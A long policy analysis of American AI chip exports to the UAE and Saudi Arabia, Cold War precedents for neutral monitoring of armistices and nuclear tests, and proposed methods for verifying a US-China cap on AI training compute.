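Even so, Washington had more power to check at this stage than at any other. A licence can limit the number of chips, exclude particular customers and require regular reports, and a company that breaks its terms may not get another. Licensing also delayed shipments. The first chips reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the framework, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington.

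### The UAE's new status

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of America's closest allies, and removed it from two groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical weapons and missiles. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the UAE was becoming more important to American strategy towards Iran, with which the United States was at war.

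Some accounts describe this as the end of chip controls on the UAE, but the text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) is narrower. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only certain recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42;
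- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences, have no stated role in the decision.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS expects both to have become American companies by then. If they have not, they will have to apply as other companies do. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The UAE's main obligation at this stage was therefore to give up majority ownership of its leading AI company, although the rule does not define what makes a company American.

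BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Exporters must still check who will use the chips and for what, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to continue full reviews of customers and end uses. But officials no longer approve each sale to a listed buyer. BIS expected to receive only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single approval can cover many chips, as G42's did in November, when it covered 35,000.

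### Who controls the campus

G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The UAE provides the site and the electricity, but Americans control most of the computing done there.

| Part of the campus | Who controls it | What the UAE can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna | Refuse entry or halt construction |
| Electricity | Emirati utilities | Cut the supply |
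| Servers | American operators, and G42 for its own share | Seize them, but not replace them without American suppliers |
| Tenants | The operators, within American export rules | Influence G42's choice of customers |
| Model weights, the files that make up a trained model | The developer, such as OpenAI | Little, without the developer's consent |
| Law | Emirati law on the site, American export law on the chips | Change only its own law |

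*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Running all year at 5 gigawatts, it would consume about 44 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the country's four nuclear reactors produce. The government could shut the site down by withholding that power, but this would ruin its own investment.

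Washington's standing rules on model weights are looser than its rules on chips. Morrison Foerster notes that in November 2026 BIS removed the export classification for advanced model weights that the Diffusion Rule had introduced. The decision to keep OpenAI's most capable models in Abu Dhabi is therefore mostly the company's own, unless the government intervenes as it did with Anthropic in June. Emirati officials can be a security concern even without legal control of the weights, because anyone who can enter the building where they are stored can steal them more easily.

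This arrangement extends the American system, with the UAE as a rich and influential partner. A neutral host would have to give the United States and China the same rights, but the UAE has promised the United States that it will cut AI ties with China. No international body owns the equipment, whereas the IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank in Kazakhstan. To inspect the servers in Abu Dhabi under some future agreement, China would need the consent of American companies and probably of the American government.

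The UAE's ambition is also mainly regional and commercial. In the *Washington Examiner* article "America holds the chips," an Emirati writer says the country wants its whole region to rent computing power there, and calls this its most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail.

The UAE's investments give it some protection against relying on a few American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund, has put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, but also into a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral. These investments do nothing to make the UAE more acceptable to China.

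### Missiles and returns

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and Iran answered American and Israeli strikes by attacking Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

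In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Gulf governments had hoped that American data centres would give Washington another reason to defend their countries, but the data centres also gave Iran more American property to attack.

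The UAE has since been revising its plan for a single campus of about 26 square kilometres, six people told Reuters. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the project continuously.

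The first phase is to stay at its current site, with extra protection. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, construction of the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts is complete, and commissioning is under way.

Dispersal would make the whole project harder to disable in one attack, but also harder to inspect. Satellites can follow construction at one enormous campus more easily than activity inside a mountain. Inspectors would also have to visit more sites and check the network links between them.

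The war has also changed the finances. Just Security draws on a cost model in which the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war, compared with two years in the United States. The model's wartime case adds a six-month delay, a 10 per cent increase in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5 per cent of the capital cost. With these changes, returns in the UAE probably fall below those in the United States.

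A rough calculation shows why such modest changes matter. Stargate UAE's first phase should cost about $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, or $3 billion per 100 megawatts. Indosat paid $43,000 per chip in Indonesia. At that price, 50,000 chips and their servers would cost $2.15 billion, leaving about $850 million of the $3 billion for buildings, power and cooling.

| Wartime change | Basis of the calculation | Extra cost over five years |
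|---|---|---|
| Dearer construction | 10% of $850 million | $85 million |
| War insurance | 0.5% of $3 billion a year | $75 million |
| Six-month delay | Capital at 10% a year, on $850 million to $3 billion | $43 million to $150 million |
| Total | | About $200 million to $310 million |

The delay costs a total of 7 to 10 per cent of the original investment, least if the owner has paid only for the buildings and most if the chips are already in storage. That could easily decide where a company builds, because GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that the total cost of a 100-megawatt centre was similar in the two countries. GovAI called its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a centre that large in the UAE, and the 22-month average should be treated with the same caution.

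The insurance figure may be too low. A 0.5 per cent premium covers the total loss of a site once in 200 years, before the insurer's own costs, and Iran damaged three sites in one month. But a company that cannot get a grid connection in the United States may accept lower returns abroad.

The UAE's dependence on foreign workers is another weakness. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Foreign engineers can leave a war zone more easily than locals, and a host needs engineers to keep its equipment running.

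### Chinese tenants after November

Before July 2026, American licences for exporting chips to the UAE limited China's remote access to them. Just Security warned that these limits would disappear for companies that no longer needed licences. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China remained, as did any assurances G42 had given Microsoft, but the exempt companies could buy new chips without the licence limits.

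The Bureau of Industry and Security largely closed this gap on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which places the worldwide limit on Chinese tenants in part 744 of the export regulations. The July rule's exemptions do not override part 744, so the two rules together should cover G42, Core42 and the eight American companies in the UAE. The control also applies to American operators, so G42 would still be covered if it became an American company.

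The restored limit may be looser than the old one, because it allows small rentals and recommendation systems, while licence conditions could have ruled out Chinese customers altogether. Intermediaries can also hide Chinese customers in Abu Dhabi as easily as in Johor.

BIS did warn that Washington may downgrade the export-control status of governments that tolerate evasion. This threat matters more to the UAE than to most countries because it has just joined the group of close partners and has a good deal to lose. BIS could use the threat to obtain customer records. But downgrading an ally during a war would also hurt Washington, and Emirati officials will know this.

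### What Washington received

Just Security argues that in July the United States gave away control over computing power without getting much in return. The UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia and no new security commitments. It also gained influence over American AI policy, because American companies will depend on its electricity and land.

The November rule partly addresses this complaint. It has an expiry date and applies only to the UAE, so the claim that G42 can now buy millions of chips for data centres at home and abroad is too broad. The loss of information is a stronger objection. A licence application describes a sale before it happens, while an investigation starts after the chips have arrived, often because someone has reported a problem. If the promised sale of G42 to American investors takes place, it could restore some oversight.

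Some critics suspect a private motive. The July rule promised "favorable" review of licence applications involving MGX, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it corrupt and demanded that the commerce secretary testify. According to her statement in ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX had also used the company's digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance.

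CNBC reported that nothing in the rule itself shows these dealings influenced it. Regulations seldom record improper motives, so this is weak evidence that there was no influence, but the timing of the investments does not establish influence either. The administration also had an ordinary strategic reason to reward the UAE, which had supported it against Iran. The family's interests still make the bargain less secure, because a later administration could justify reversing it as an anti-corruption measure. That is a serious risk for a host whose chips last about five years and buildings last for decades.

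Supporters of the deal first point to the shortage of electricity. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that Gulf states with ample energy are becoming useful just as American data centres strain the grid. Its forecast that the region will have more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 predates the war. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States has to build computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China, and that early access will encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese.

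These arguments support American-run data centres in the UAE more clearly than they support G42's share. Microsoft or OpenAI can use Emirati electricity without any Emirati company owning the chips. The case for G42's share depends on loyalty. G42 might return to Huawei if Washington refused it chips, but would find that difficult if it had American owners and servers. SemiAnalysis adds that the ties will deepen if Washington enforces tight security rules, but the July rule relaxed them.

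### Saudi terms

Saudi Arabia received the same number of chips as the UAE in November 2025, with the same general conditions, but it did not receive the change of status in July. In November 2026, BIS restored the older licence requirements for several country groups, including the group of missile concern to which Saudi Arabia belongs. American companies' exemptions in the UAE do not apply in Saudi Arabia. xAI, which plans a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*, can import chips into Abu Dhabi without a licence but would need one for the Saudi site.

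Washington has therefore kept more control over Saudi Arabia, which has made fewer public commitments to it than the UAE has. Having fewer commitments leaves Saudi Arabia slightly freer than the UAE to deal with China. But Humain's plans depend on American chips, so the Saudi government would have difficulty acting as an independent custodian while it waits for the next licence.

Humain received some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services are reportedly using them. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the company is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres and says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule despite the war. Six gigawatts would need about 3 million chips, and the November 2025 licence covered little more than 1 per cent of that. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the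 UAE's terms. If Washington agrees, it will have to rely on the worldwide rule to control Chinese customers in Saudi data centres too.

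## Neutral monitors of armistices and nuclear tests

Hosting American chips has drawn the UAE and Saudi Arabia closer to the United States, but a verifier has to satisfy both rival powers. Neutral and non-aligned states tried several times during the Cold War to monitor rivals. They achieved little when they needed the rivals' permission to enter, and considerably more when they could gather evidence from abroad.

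### Inspection teams in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting between the American-led UN Command and the North Korean and Chinese armies. Neither side could bring more troops or weapons into Korea, but each could rotate soldiers and replace worn-out weapons one for one with others of the same type. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance and report to a joint military commission of the two sides.

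The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), which monitored the Korean armistice, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. With two members from each side and no tie-breaking vote, either pair could block an investigation.

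The commission had 20 inspection teams, each with two officers from each pair. Ten teams were stationed at the only places where troops and weapons could lawfully enter, five in the North and five in the South. Ten mobile teams investigated alleged violations elsewhere. In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week at the border station of Manpo, and the contents always matched the declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, inspected the railway stations at Sinuiju in November 1953 and found apples and scrap metal. He thought the commission needed about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

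In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed the North had brought in jet fighters in containers since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused, then delayed. The team that eventually went found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the base's flight records to establish when the fighters there had arrived, but the base commander refused to show them. The four members made no report because they could not agree on what it should say.

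The South was more open at first, but from April 1954 it imposed similar restrictions. Around New Year 1955, its police chief told the Polish and Czechoslovak members that he could not guarantee their safety.

By 1956 the UN Command could not replace its aircraft with identical types, as the armistice's rule on replacing weapons required, because manufacturers no longer made spare parts for them. An American official complained of this to Sweden's ambassador, Erik Boheman, and said the North had brought in some 450 aircraft, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 25, 1956* (1956). China had just proposed keeping one team in each half of the country. Boheman called the proposal a sham, because Sweden would still bear some responsibility for figures it could not check.

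On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. It said it had submitted 1,969 reports on combat equipment while the North had submitted 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The British government told parliament that the arrangement had become an "inequitable burden" (Hansard, 1956). By 12 June all the teams had withdrawn to the demilitarised zone. A year later the UN Command also suspended the limit on weapons, after the American secretary of state announced that nuclear warheads would go to South Korea.

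The North did obstruct the commission, but this also suited the Americans. In January 1955, the UN commander had proposed abolishing the commission because it interfered with his military activities. The UN Command also claimed to have cooperated fully, without mentioning its own restrictions on inspectors.

Sweden and Switzerland resisted American pressure to leave the commission, and both Korean governments later came to value it. By then it no longer prevented either from rearming, and it showed that the armistice still existed. Dodis (2023), the research centre that publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, notes that Switzerland still serves on the commission with Sweden, although inspections stopped in 1956.

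### Vietnam's Indian chair

In July 1954 the Geneva agreements ended France's war in Indochina and temporarily divided Vietnam. They banned new weapons and foreign bases and set up an international commission chaired by India, with Canada and Poland as the other members. Major decisions required all three members to agree, and the commission had no enforcement power.

The commission worked fairly well for a year, according to *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023), a collection of Canadian diplomats' recollections. France wanted to leave and the communist Viet Minh wanted the French out, so both had reason to cooperate. The commission helped them exchange prisoners, and about 800,000 civilians moved from north to south. But the United States had not signed the agreements, and after the French left, the commission had to supervise them even though South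 Vietnam, one of the two remaining governments, had never accepted them.

Access worsened on both sides. Civilian members of the commission needed permission to leave Hanoi. In the South, one mobile team lost 97 days to delays and never managed to investigate, according to the commission's fourth report, as quoted in *We Open the File*, a North Vietnamese polemic on the Marxists Internet Archive. By 1962 the commission was complaining that South Vietnam had persistently denied it the right to inspect since the previous December.

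The Canadians could not remember Poland ever voting against North Vietnam, so India's vote mattered a great deal. They thought Indian chairmen sought compromise even when the facts called for a finding against the North. Their opponents suspected India of the opposite bias. In a record in the University of Maryland's digital archive, a North Vietnamese official, Ha Van Lau, claims that the commission took American orders through its Indian delegate. Complaints from both sides do not prove that India was fair. It disliked the Western military presence in Asia and expected the Viet Minh to win, and after its war with China in late 1962 it wanted Soviet support.

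India took a clear position in June 1962, when it joined Canada in a special report and rebutted Poland's dissent. India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent men and weapons to attack the South, and that American military aid to the South amounted to a de facto alliance. The report went to Britain and the Soviet Union, which had jointly chaired the Geneva conference. Hansard (1962) records that Britain stressed the findings against the North, and that the Soviet Union replied that American violations had caused the trouble. Nothing changed in Vietnam. The next year, Canadian and Indian officials completed a legal study of the North's subversion, but India refused to release it for two years.

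Some Canadian staff passed information to the Americans, so Canada was not purely neutral either. When the United States left the war in 1973, a new commission repeated the Korean design, with Canada and Indonesia on one side and Poland and Hungary on the other, and it too required unanimity. Canada withdrew after six months.

### The memorandum of the eight

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. They disagreed most about underground tests, which shake the earth much as earthquakes do. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

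On 16 April 1962 Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden proposed a compromise in a joint memorandum, ENDC/28. Existing national observation posts, with new ones if necessary, would send their data to an international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries. If the commission found a suspicious event, the state concerned would have to supply the facts needed to explain it. To do so, states "could invite the Commission to visit their territories".

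Each side interpreted that last provision in its own favor. In the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Soviet delegation argued that an invitation was voluntary and accused the West of turning it into compulsory inspection. The American delegation rejected "invitational inspection" as a misreading, and could cite the duty to supply facts. But it warned Washington that if the Soviet Union produced a draft treaty supposedly based on the memorandum, "we would be in difficult position" (US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*).

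The eight sponsors said they had offered new ideas, not a finished treaty. They probably left the text vague on purpose, and this kept both powers discussing the same text. But a vague text could not settle whether a state could refuse a visit, which was the point in dispute. Even a commission of neutral scientists would have needed the Soviet government's permission to enter the country.

Over the following winter the argument narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet government offered two or three, and the United States came down to seven. They never agreed, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could detect those tests well enough with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It still allowed underground tests, which also suited weapons laboratories that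 wanted to continue testing.

### Evidence from outside the country

Seismology gradually made some of these inspections less necessary. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so stations all around it should first record a push. An earthquake is usually a slip along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Earthquakes also tend to produce stronger surface waves than explosions with the same initial pulse, and many begin deeper than anyone can drill. Scientists can measure all of this from thousands of kilometres away, without the permission of the state concerned.

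On 1 August 1986, while the Soviet Union said it had stopped testing, a tremor occurred near its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Data from stations in the region were inconclusive, but data from more distant stations showed that it was an earthquake, according to Smith in *Geosciences*. Foreign scientists could therefore clear a state of suspicion as well as accuse it, even if that state had made no promise to admit them.

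Norway and Sweden were well placed for this work. NORSAR, a Norwegian observatory, reported that its array of instruments could detect seismic events across most of the northern hemisphere. Because many countries recorded the same seismic waves, a small state could check an American or Soviet claim, and others could check its analysis.

Console's *The GSE Story* recounts that a 1969 study envisaged a worldwide network of 50 to 100 good stations, but acknowledged that a state might evade detection by muffling an explosion. The usual way to muffle one is to set it off in a large underground cavity.

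Measuring the size of a test from a distance was also hard, and local access helped. From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union observed a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher there. A tenfold increase in yield adds only about 0.75 units. Applying the Nevada scale to a Semipalatinsk test would therefore overestimate its yield by a factor of about 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, and a test at the 150-kiloton limit would look like one of more than 400 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and measurements near the site could help show whether those officials had allowed enough for the difference in rock.

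### Twenty years of preparation

Sweden wanted at least partial progress while the powers disagreed about whether a full test ban could be verified (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). It proposed a technical group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Most members were government-appointed seismologists. Ola Dahlman of Sweden later chaired the group, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary throughout its 20-year existence.

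The group was designing an international monitoring system, not judging whether anyone had cheated, so unanimity was much easier than in Korea or Vietnam. When Dahlman submitted the group's third report in 1984, he noted that the members had adopted it unanimously (Conference on Disarmament, 1984). According to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, the group could study only seismic methods for political reasons, although detecting tests in the air or the ocean requires others. The group also ran large trials in which national stations exchanged data, so by the time governments were ready to negotiate a treaty, scientists from both blocs had worked on much of the system together.

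The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania made a more ambitious offer. In January 1985 they called for a complete halt to nuclear testing. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests that August and invited the United States to do the same. At Ixtapa in Mexico on 7 August 1986, the six issued a declaration and a separate document on verification, listed in the United Nations' *Letter dated 86/08/13 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament* (1986). They offered to help set up temporary monitoring stations at the American and Soviet test sites and to place observers at existing stations elsewhere in both countries.

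The six had two useful assets, Swedish seismologists and a membership that neither superpower controlled. But the Reagan administration held that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, an objection that better monitoring could not answer. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the six never got to monitor a halt. When they met again in Stockholm in January 1988, they proposed that the United Nations monitor a ban, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*.

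American scientists reached the Soviet test site first, acting independently of their government. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By mid-July the first instruments were in place near Semipalatinsk. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions there to test the stations' sensitivity and measure how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves.

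The project undermined the old claim that the Soviet government would never admit foreign monitors. But the monitors came from the rival power, so the project did not establish a role for neutrals. The two governments began official talks on testing in November 1987 and arranged to measure each other's explosions. Rivals willing to inspect each other directly may see little reason to bring in a third country.

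The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, combined remote monitoring with inspection. It provides for 337 facilities, of which 170 are seismic stations. The rest detect sound waves in the ocean and air or radioactive particles. Host countries run most of the stations, and a centre in Vienna processes the data and distributes them to all members. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, the seismic network needed calibration before it could locate events accurately, and from 1999 Ringdal led this work with specialists from about twenty countries.

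The network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests without the country's cooperation. A host country can still interfere with stations on its own territory. After an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped sending radiation data for a time, though stations elsewhere kept sending it.

The treaty also lets members obtain an on-site inspection if 30 of the 51 states on its executive council approve. A majority can thus overrule the suspected state's supporters, which was impossible in Korea. But this provision has never been used, because the treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, which had backed both the 1962 memorandum and the six-nation offer, has not signed. The monitoring network has still worked for years because it depends far less on the consent of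 the monitored state.

### Dismantling a warhead without seeing it

An inspector has to be in the building to confirm that a state has dismantled a particular warhead, because no remote instrument can do it. But the warhead's design is secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. A Norwegian inspector who learned too much about the design could therefore put both Norway and the inspected state in breach of the treaty.

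In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together on how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. Hoibraten (2011) calls this the first such collaboration between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state. They used an imaginary weapon and two imaginary countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania. At first Britain played Luvania, the inspector, and Norway played Torland. Norway had no warhead secrets, so the teams could make mistakes without revealing any.

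| Exercise | Played the nuclear-armed host | Played the non-nuclear inspectors | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Norway | Britain | Visit the site and agree what inspectors could do |
| June 2009 | Norway | Britain | Follow the dismantlement of one warhead |
| 2010 | Britain | Norway | Visit a site, with more attention to safety and security rules |

One of the two methods the teams developed was managed access. The host escorts inspectors, covers sensitive objects and limits where they go, but tries to give them enough evidence by other means. For example, inspectors can seal a container and later check that the seal is intact.

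An information barrier lets inspectors measure an object they are not allowed to see. A detector beside the closed container records the object's radiation. The full measurement could reveal details of the design, so a sealed unit processes it and passes on only an agreed, unclassified result. For example, a light may turn green only if the object meets a set criterion. Inspectors of data centres would face a similar problem with models and customers' data.

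Both sides have to trust the sealed unit. The inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green every time, and the host may fear that the inspectors have hidden a recorder inside. Britain and Norway therefore designed the hardware and software together, according to a presentation published by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016). Keeping the device simple makes it easier to check. The host can also supply several copies, from which the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take apart.

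In June 2009 the teams field-tested the equipment for the first time, using two jointly designed prototypes, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). The trials supported the idea that inspectors from a non-nuclear state could contribute usefully without learning the warhead's design. They did not prove that the method would work on a real warhead, whose owner would be more nervous and might be trying to cheat. A green light also shows only that the object meets the chosen criterion. If that criterion is the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, a lump of plutonium in a box could pass, so inspectors still need reason to believe that the object was a warhead when it arrived.

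The exercises also did not test neutrality, since Britain and Norway are NATO allies with long experience of working together. Sweden and the United States joined them for a larger exercise in Britain in 2017. A separate partnership of more than two dozen countries judged that multilateral monitoring of dismantlement should be possible, though "tough challenges remain" (IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*).

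Even close allies found it hard to maintain trust during an inspection. In 2010 and 2011 Britain and the United States ran a joint exercise in which participants played hosts and inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence between them "could be easily disrupted".

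## Proposals for neutral verification of AI agreements

An inspector in a data centre would have to check something its owner wants to keep secret, as the Norwegians did with the mock warhead. Several research groups have designed ways the United States and China could check an AI agreement despite this secrecy. Third countries would have some useful work under these designs, though more of it would be hosting and record-keeping than judging who has cheated.

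### A cap on training runs

The two powers could agree to ban anyone from training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for such a ban, with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, or about 3.4 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^27 operations would therefore occupy about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, while a run of 10^24 would need about 290 to finish in the same time.

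Such a cap is a crude rule. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use one as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. But it gives inspectors definite things to establish: where the chips are, what they are running, and whether there are undeclared chips.

### Where the chips are

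A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

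To comply with the agreement, Beijing would have to declare the chips smuggled into China, but it would be very unlikely to send Washington a list that American prosecutors could use against the sellers. A third state could act as a neutral registrar, holding the list under a treaty that kept it out of court and telling the two powers only the totals and any discrepancies. Encryption could also hide the list, but it would not protect the sellers once someone had to read it.

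A third state also has legal powers on its own territory that neither rival has there. In Johor or Jakarta, local officials can enter a building, demand customs records and find out who pays the electricity bill.

Engineers can locate a chip remotely by timing its replies. A trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is less than 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but achievable with existing technology. Both powers would have to trust the server, so a neutral country might be a good place for it.

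### Checking a declared site

Inspectors still have to confirm that the chips are in the racks. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 0.99, and the chance that *n* chosen chips are all present is 0.99^n. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, the inspectors need

1 − 0.99^n ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

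They must therefore make 299 checks. The answer would be almost the same for a site with a million chips, which makes sampling cheap.

Random sampling works only if the inspectors pick the chips themselves, one at a time. If they instead examined every chip in five randomly chosen racks of 72, they would check 360 chips but have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching an owner who had removed 1 per cent of the racks whole. At a very large site, even a small percentage can be a significant number of chips. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, which could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a month. To detect a loss of 1,000 chips from that site with 95 per cent confidence, inspectors would need 2,995 checks.

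Inspecting declared sites cannot reveal hidden ones, because inspectors sample only from the list of declared chips. If a state declares 100,000 chips and keeps 20,000 more in a tunnel, inspectors could examine all 100,000, find every one in place and still miss the other 20,000.

### What the chips are running

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. One relies on features inside the chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

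Attestation is the method that works inside the chip. The chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software and data that the operator has loaded. If the operator later claims to have run a different program, the signature will not match. This could be the most precise method, but Beijing would have to trust that Nvidia had hidden nothing in its chips, and Washington would have to trust Huawei in the same way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

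A network tap avoids some of this problem because it is a separate and much simpler device, which both sides can take apart. It computes a fingerprint of the data passing between machines, a short code that changes if any of the data change but cannot be used to reconstruct them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic into and out of a data centre. If the owner later leaves a training run out of its declaration, the declared work will not account for all the recorded traffic.

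Power sensors are cruder. They can show that a supposedly idle data hall is drawing 100 megawatts, but not which model is being trained there. Inspectors can combine the readings with a partial rerun of the declared work to check whether it gives the same result and accounts for the power used.

Someone eventually has to compare the fingerprints with the real data. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in a second data centre on neutral territory, which both powers would inspect and help to secure. The owner would encrypt its data and send it there. Machines would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints, run the other side's tests, report the results to both powers and delete everything. For a training cap, the result could simply be "under" or "over".

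The host of this centre would provide land, guards, electricity and legal immunity. It would not have to decide whether anyone had broken the agreement. The powers would check the machines themselves, so they would not have to trust the host's technical judgement. The host's role is closer to Kazakhstan's for the fuel bank than to Sweden's in Korea.

Harack and colleagues mention two smaller jobs for a third party. It could hold an extra set of encryption keys, so that the rivals could not unlock the data without it. It could also supply a third network device to run alongside one from each power. If the two powers' devices disagreed, the third would usually show which was faulty.

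On its own, the scheme cannot verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because data can then enter or leave unseen. The neutral centre would also handle the most valuable secrets of both countries' AI developers, which would make it an extraordinary target for spies.

### Undeclared sites

A lower cap makes a hidden data centre harder to find, because a smaller site is enough to break the cap. The times below assume the same speed per H100 as before, and the descriptions of visibility follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

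| Hidden H100s | Power | View from a satellite | Time to reach 10^27 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Hard to conceal | 10 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 8 years | 1 month | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles other commercial buildings | 80 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 800 years | 8 years | 10 months |

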